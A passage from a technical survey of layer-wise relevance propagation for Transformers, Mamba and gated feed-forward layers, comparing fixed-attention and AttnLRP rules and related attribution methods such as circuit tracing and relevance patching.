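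### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

You et al. used BERT-base models trained to judge film reviews. They hid one token at a time from the attention heads, recorded how much the predicted class's score changed, and correlated these changes with the tokens' relevances. They also ran a deletion test similar to the one on LLaMA 2.

| Explanation | Short reviews, correlation | Short reviews, deletion | Long reviews, correlation | Long reviews, deletion |
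|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

On short reviews, fixed attention agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did, but its correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the leave-one-out scores. On long reviews, there was almost no difference between the two methods. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more related words, which would make the effect of removing any one of them harder to predict.

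They then combined the methods, starting with AttnLRP and holding attention fixed in only some of BERT's 12 layers.

| Layers with fixed attention | Short reviews, correlation | Long reviews, correlation | Long reviews, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 1–8 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 6.33 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
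| All | 0.52 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On short reviews, holding attention fixed in the last six layers worked slightly better than holding it fixed in every layer. Holding it fixed in layer 10 alone raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest effect of any single layer. You et al. conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes most of its errors in the middle and later layers. They also found that attention is flatter in several of these layers, and the rule's linear approximation can be badly wrong when attention is flatter.

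The results on long reviews only partly support this conclusion. Fixing attention in the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20, while fixing it in the first eight raised it to 0.30. Fixing it in the middle layers helped on both datasets, but fixing it in the last two did not.

The deletion scores on short reviews are too unstable to separate the methods. With attention fixed in layers 2 to 12, the score was 0.98. Fixing it in layer 1 as well lowered the score by 0.19, to 0.79, while the two complete methods differed by only 0.04.

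### Image Transformers

The treatment of attention has made little difference in deletion tests on image models. Achtibat and colleagues tested three Transformers on photographs, deleting pixels instead of words.

| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Fixed attention, gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

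The gamma rule is an alternative to the epsilon rule for weighted sums. When the sum is positive, the gamma rule multiplies the positive contributions by $1 + \gamma$ before dividing the relevance, which reduces the noise caused by large contributions that nearly cancel. For example, if a relevance of 1 is divided between contributions of 10 and −9.9, their shares are 100 and −99 when $\gamma$ is 0. When $\gamma$ is 0.05, the value used in most of the linear layers, the shares are 17.5 and −16.5.

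On ViT-B-16, changing the rule for weighted sums raised the score by 3.53, while changing the treatment of attention added 0.13. If both had been changed at once, AttnLRP would have been credited with an improvement that is also possible when attention is treated as fixed. Achtibat and colleagues themselves recommend bypassing the softmax in image models when speed is a priority.

*HiLRP* made fixed attention the default because it conserved much more relevance than AttnLRP's softmax rule, meaning that its relevance scores came closer to adding up to the prediction. On ViT-B, the softmax rule located the object in the photograph better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large.

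Neither property shows that an explanation is accurate. Conservation fixes only the total relevance, and locating objects is a weak test on these photographs because the objects are mostly large and near the center. On two measures of localization, using the same bell-shaped map for every photograph scored higher than every real explanation method.

*HiLRP* also reports large advantages over AttnLRP on image Transformers that merge patches or use other forms of attention. Those results don't isolate the effect of the attention rule, because the version of AttnLRP in the comparison had no rules for several other operations in these networks.

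### Why the tests disagree

Two of the studies used BERT-base and reached opposite results. AttnLRP was better at finding the subject of a verb, while fixed attention was closer to leave-one-out scores on short reviews. The studies differed in their tasks, their training, and which part of the explanation counted toward the result.

| Test | What counts in the explanation | AttnLRP higher | Fixed attention higher | Little difference |
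|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Order of all the inputs | LLaMA 2 | BERT, long reviews | BERT, short reviews; image Transformers |
| Known answer | Rank of a few marked words | Mixtral, Flan-T5, BERT, Llama 3.2 | GPT-2 | – |
| Leave-one-out | Relative size of every score | – | BERT, short reviews | BERT, long reviews |

The lookup prompt "a:3, b:7, b:?" shows how much this matters. The attention head at the question mark had to find the digit paired with "b". The comparison below measures a token's effect as the drop in the score difference when another token replaces it, and uses the most relevance that AttnLRP can assign to the first "b".

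| Token | Effect of replacing it | Fixed attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final "b" | 9.6 | 0 | 0.19 |
| "7" | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.45 |
| First "b" | 4.8 | 0 | 0.19 |
| "3" | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

A deletion test can distinguish the two methods, but a known-answer test that marks "7" as correct can't, because both methods rank "7" first. Fixed attention gives both occurrences of "b" a relevance of zero, the same as any punctuation that has no effect, while AttnLRP ranks them above the punctuation. If we remove the least relevant tokens first, the lookup therefore stays intact for longer under AttnLRP's order.

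However, the correlation with the true effects hardly improves, rising from 0.03 with fixed attention to 0.10 with AttnLRP for these four tokens. A relevance of 0.19 is enough to put a token in a better position, but it is far below the effect of 9.6.

Errors in size can also hurt a correlation more than a ranking. In the example of flat attention with match scores of 50, AttnLRP gave a key a relevance of 9.38, although removing it would change the output by only 1.50. If that token belongs near the top anyway, the error barely changes its rank, but one score that large can dominate the correlation for the whole sentence. This may partly explain why AttnLRP does well in ranking tests but poorly on leave-one-out.

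Deletion tests can also detect repeated evidence that leave-one-out scores miss. This may be one reason the leave-one-out scores reached only 3.14 in the deletion test on the long reviews, less than half the result of either LRP method. Part of this gap may also arise because You and colleagues deleted blocks of 16 tokens in that test but computed leave-one-out scores for single tokens.

The layer experiment on the same reviews shows the conflict within a single model. Holding attention fixed in the last two layers improved the deletion score but lowered the correlation with leave-one-out, so whether to keep that change depends on which measure is used to choose the rule.

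## Where else is one factor of a product held fixed?

Several tools for studying language models also hold attention weights constant, though their developers call this freezing the attention pattern or making the attention layer linear rather than a relevance rule. Like the fixed-attention rule, these tools do not explain why a head attends where it does, and some researchers have added a second analysis to find out.

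### Adding up a prediction in the forward direction

ALTI-Logit, which did best on GPT-2 in the grammar comparison, has no backward pass. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, start from the fact that every layer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream. The score of a possible next word $w$ is the product of the final vector and a trained vector $U_w$, so it is a sum of contributions:

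$$\mathrm{score}_w = x^0 U_w + \sum_l \mathrm{attn}^l\, U_w + \sum_l \mathrm{ffn}^l\, U_w.$$

Here $x^0$ is the vector of the last input token, and $\mathrm{attn}^l$ and $\mathrm{ffn}^l$ are what the attention heads and the feed-forward part of layer $l$ add at that position.

ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights and the standard deviation in the normalization layer as constants to divide an attention output among the tokens. Arras and colleagues point out that LRP for Transformers does the same. The output is then a sum of one linear term per token, plus biases, and each term raises or lowers the score by a definite amount.

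In later layers, however, the vector at each position is a mixture of several tokens. ALTI-Logit therefore estimates what proportion of each vector came from each vector in the layer below, and multiplies these proportions through the layers. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which the model predicts "time" and two positions add 10 and 4 to its score. If "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, then "upon" is credited with 10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6 of that score.

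This is coarser than LRP, which follows each entry of a vector separately. "Upon" would receive half of the 10 even if the entries that favor "time" all came from another word. ALTI-Logit also doesn't trace the feed-forward outputs back to the tokens. It lists their contributions to the score separately, so the token scores alone don't add up to the prediction.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested a simpler version without the mixing step. On GPT-2 small, both versions ranked the grammatically decisive word higher than gradient methods or word deletion did. The full method outperformed the simpler one mainly when that word was far from the prediction. Neither version explains why a head attended to the word.

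### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, hold attention constant for a different purpose. In *Circuit Tracing*, they draw attribution graphs, which map the steps behind a single prediction. The nodes are mostly features, learned units that people can often interpret, such as one that is active on the name "Sally". The features come from a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers with only a few active units at a time. The edges show how strongly one feature drives another.

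Information travels between features through attention heads, normalization layers and skip connections. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at the values they take on the prompt. The rest of the path is linear, so the input to a feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 3, a head attends to its token with weight 0.8, and the trained weights along the path multiply the result by 0.5. The edge is 3 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 1.2, and doubling the activation doubles the edge to 2.4. In the real model, doubling the activation could also change the attention weight, in which case the effect would no longer be proportional.

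The edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by a derivative computed with the frozen quantities detached. The same calculation reproduces the signal-take-all rule in LRP, but here it runs between pairs of features instead of from the output to the input.

The graphs show which information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but not to the earlier "Aunt" that marks it as the right name. When the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list but doesn't show how the model identified 1945, the answer next to that letter, as correct.

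These are real versions of the lookup prompt "a:3, b:7, b:?". Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. They also suspect that a word can be important even if its edge is weak. In a prompt asking for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no direct influence on the answer. They think this is because it acts mainly on attention.

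Other researchers can make such graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source package for models that already have transcoders.

### Crediting pairs instead of single factors

Four months later, the same group published a way to explain the attention scores. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features, $\sum_a u_a$ and $\sum_b v_b$. With $W_{QK}$ as the matrix that combines the head's query and key weights, the match score is

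$$\Big(\sum_a u_a\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_b v_b\Big) = \sum_{a,b} u_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_b,$$

leaving out biases and the part of each vector that the features fail to capture. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one from the query side and one from the key side. Kamath and colleagues leave the terms whole, so they never have to decide how to divide a product between its factors. In the lookup prompt, the score for "7" would consist mainly of one term that pairs the "b" in the query with the "b" in the key.

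The drawback is the number of terms. If each side has 100 active features, a single score has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features, and every head computes a score for every pair of positions it compares.

A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine, so Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of each edge passes through each head. This is impractical in the original graphs because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore switched to features that describe the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. As a result, effects that pass through feed-forward layers are no longer linear.

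For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this analysis found heads that attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the most important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice example, heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. The researchers could change the model's choice by suppressing this feature at the right answer and adding it at a wrong one.

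These interventions are stronger evidence than the decomposition alone, because they change the model's behavior in the predicted way. But the decomposition explains only the scores that enter the softmax. A token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores, which Kamath and colleagues still have to look through by hand.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem without training a transcoder. Its method, ACC++, uses a single forward pass to search for the few directions in the token vectors that cause a head to attend from one token to another.

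### Predicting what a replacement would do

Researchers also use LRP to find a model's circuits, the groups of components responsible for a particular behavior. The most direct way to find a circuit is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on a similar prompt and measures the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient.

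Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. For a component with activation $n$, the estimate is

$$\hat c = (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}})^{\top} \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the component's relevance per unit of activation. They hold attention weights and the normalization factor constant and use the equal-split rule for other multiplicative gates. The method, called relevance patching, takes two forward passes and one backward pass, as attribution patching does.

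Each test pair had a prompt like "After Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a ring to", where the model should predict "Ann", and a second prompt with the two names swapped. Across 100 pairs and eight models, relevance patching agreed better with activation patching than attribution patching did. The difference was largest for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

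Rezaei Jafari and colleagues changed several rules at once, so it is unclear how much of this improvement comes from holding attention fixed. The normalization rule may well matter more, as it did in the 2022 tests of LRP on Transformers. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, had already said that LayerNorm caused much of the method's trouble in the residual stream.

The gains were smaller for the outputs of attention layers, perhaps partly because attention is held fixed. If a component's only effect is to change where a later head attends, relevance patching estimates that effect as zero, while activation patching measures it in full. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest studying gradients in attention more closely and choosing the rules there more carefully.

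A second experiment tested relevance patching on finding the features that a small model, Pythia-70M, uses to match verbs with their subjects. It kept only the high-scoring features and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The resulting circuits did about as well as those found with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps along the path between the two inputs. Relevance patching is therefore an efficient way to find components that supply content, but it doesn't solve the problem of components that direct attention.

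### Two rules in one state space model

Holding one factor constant doesn't have to be a choice for a whole network. *MambaLRP* does it for some products and uses the equal split for another. Its subject is Mamba, a family of models that process text with a recurrent memory instead of attention. In simplified form, the memory $h_t$ and its output $y_t$ are

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

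This is a state space model, called "selective" because $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input. They work much like the forget, input and output gates of an LSTM. Mamba then multiplies $y_t$ by another gate, computed by applying SiLU to a weighted sum of the current token's vector. SiLU is itself a product, $z \cdot \sigma(z)$.

| Product | Held constant | Receives relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping old memory, $A_t h_{t-1}$ | $A_t$ | $h_{t-1}$ |
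| Writing to memory, $B_t x_t$ | $B_t$ | $x_t$ |
| Reading from memory, $C_t h_t$ | $C_t$ | $h_t$ |
| SiLU, $z \cdot \sigma(z)$ | $\sigma(z)$ | $z$ |
| Memory output times final gate | neither | half to each |

In the first three rows, one factor is held fixed to conserve total relevance. Plain gradients also send relevance through $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$, which changes the total. The LSTM derivation starts from a sigmoid gate, so it doesn't carry over directly to $C_t$, which is a plain weighted sum that can be zero or negative.

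To see what the equal split does at the final gate, suppose the old memory is 2 and the current input is 1, with $A_t = 0.5$, $B_t = 0.8$ and $C_t = 1$. The memory becomes $0.5 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.8$. If the final gate is 0.5, the output is $0.5 \times 1.8 = 0.9$.

| Treatment of the final gate | Earlier tokens, through the old memory | Current token |
|---|---|---|
| Gate held constant | 0.50 | 0.40 |
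| Equal split | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Memory output held constant | 0 | 0.90 |

The gate depends only on the current token, so any relevance it receives goes to that token. The last option would therefore keep relevance from reaching earlier tokens through this product. MambaLRP rejects it without a test because the memory branch carries information over long distances.

They compared the other two options in deletion tests on film reviews and photographs. An ablation in the same study also tested ordinary gradients at the final gate. Higher scores are better.

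| Treatment of the final gate | Film reviews | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Ordinary gradients | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate held constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |

Holding the gate constant did worse than using ordinary gradients with no special rule, even though those gradients double the relevance at this product. The doubling still gives the two factors equal shares and only overweights them relative to the skip connection around the block. In these tests, giving the gate a share evidently mattered more than keeping the total relevance correct.

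Holding one factor constant was essential for the products inside the memory, although it was harmful for another product in the same network. When the developers stopped holding $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ constant, the scores fell to 0.577 and 0.144, by far the largest drop in the ablation.

MambaLRP does not separately analyze the factors it holds constant. In one test, a Mamba model had to repeat a passkey from a text that contained both "The pass key is 6300" and "Pass the key to room 6300". The model produced the right digits, but the relevance pointed to the room number. This is a useful warning that the model may have been right by accident. But the explanation can't show what made the model retain that copy of the number, because the values that control the memory receive no relevance.

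### Which branch of a feed-forward layer is the gate?

Many current language models, including the Llama family, have a similar product in their feed-forward layers. Two weighted sums, $a$ and $b$, start from the same token vector, and the layer computes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(a) \cdot b = \sigma(a) \cdot a \cdot b.$$

Programmers usually call the SiLU branch the gate. The name fits when $a$ is very negative. At $a = -5$, SiLU gives −0.03, so the output is only $-0.03b$. But at $a = 5$ it gives 4.97, so the output is close to the product $a \cdot b$, in which neither factor has a special role.

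Only $\sigma(a)$ always lies between 0 and 1. If we hold it constant, as LRP usually does for activation functions, the remaining factors, $a$ and $b$, are ordinary weighted sums. Either can be zero, positive or negative, so the argument from the LSTM's activation functions gives no reason to prefer one over the other. For $a = 2$ and $b = -1$, the product $a\,\sigma(a)\,b$ is −1.76, and the possible explanations differ widely.

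| Treatment | Relevance of $a$ | Relevance of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU branch held constant | 0 | −1.76 |
| Other branch held constant | −1.76 | 0 |
| Equal split | −0.88 | −0.88 |

Both branches take the same token vector as input, so within the layer the choice of rule changes which entries of that vector receive relevance but doesn't move relevance between tokens. Those entries may have come from different tokens in earlier layers.

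Relevance patching uses the equal split for such gates, so it doesn't have to choose which factor is the gate. The MambaLRP paper also recommends its rule for multiplicative gates in other recent architectures. The available tests are evidence against treating the SiLU branch as a pure gate. On LLaMA 2, Achtibat and colleagues' deletion scores rose when they replaced a constant SiLU branch with the equal split, and Mamba's final gate is a SiLU branch too. However, neither study tried holding the other branch constant, so the results don't show whether the equal split is better than that choice.

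### A rule for every multiplication

A person applying LRP by hand can consider each product separately, but a tool that assigns rules automatically has only the record of operations that the software keeps for computing gradients. DynamicLRP, a tool by Lee and Millan Arias, uses this record to attach a rule to each elementary operation.

The software stores only the values it needs for the derivatives. The derivatives of an addition are 1, so the software doesn't store the terms. DynamicLRP has to recover them from elsewhere in the record before it can divide relevance between them, and much of its design deals with this problem. For a multiplication, the derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor, so the software stores both, but the record doesn't mark either one as the gate.

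The type of operation doesn't determine whether one factor should be held fixed. A matrix multiplication can combine an input with trained weights, a query with a key, or attention weights with values. In the first case all the relevance should go to the input, while in the other two the network computed both factors.

Lee and Millan Arias made the treatment of attention a setting and chose it for each model, so someone still has to decide what the explanation should include. They switched on AttnLRP's rules for Flan-T5 but not for RoBERTa, another language model. For an image Transformer, they sent relevance only through the last multiplication in each attention layer and skipped the softmax, so queries and keys received none. With these settings, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP's own software both scored 1.46 in a deletion test on the image model.

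Normalization raises the same issue. If a program uses the built-in LayerNorm operation, a tool can recognize it and hold the scaling factor constant. If the program instead computes the normalization from averages, a square root and a multiplication, the multiplication looks like any other product. An automatic equal split would then assign half of the relevance to the scaling factor, although the network computes the same function. High coverage of operations doesn't rule this out, because coverage measures only whether each operation has a rule.

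A tool could recover some of the missing information by tracing where each factor came from. It could treat trained weights as constants and any sigmoid or softmax output as a gate. That would handle linear layers, standard LSTMs and the mixing step in attention. For queries and keys, or the two branches of a gated feed-forward layer, the user would still have to tell the tool how to treat the factors.
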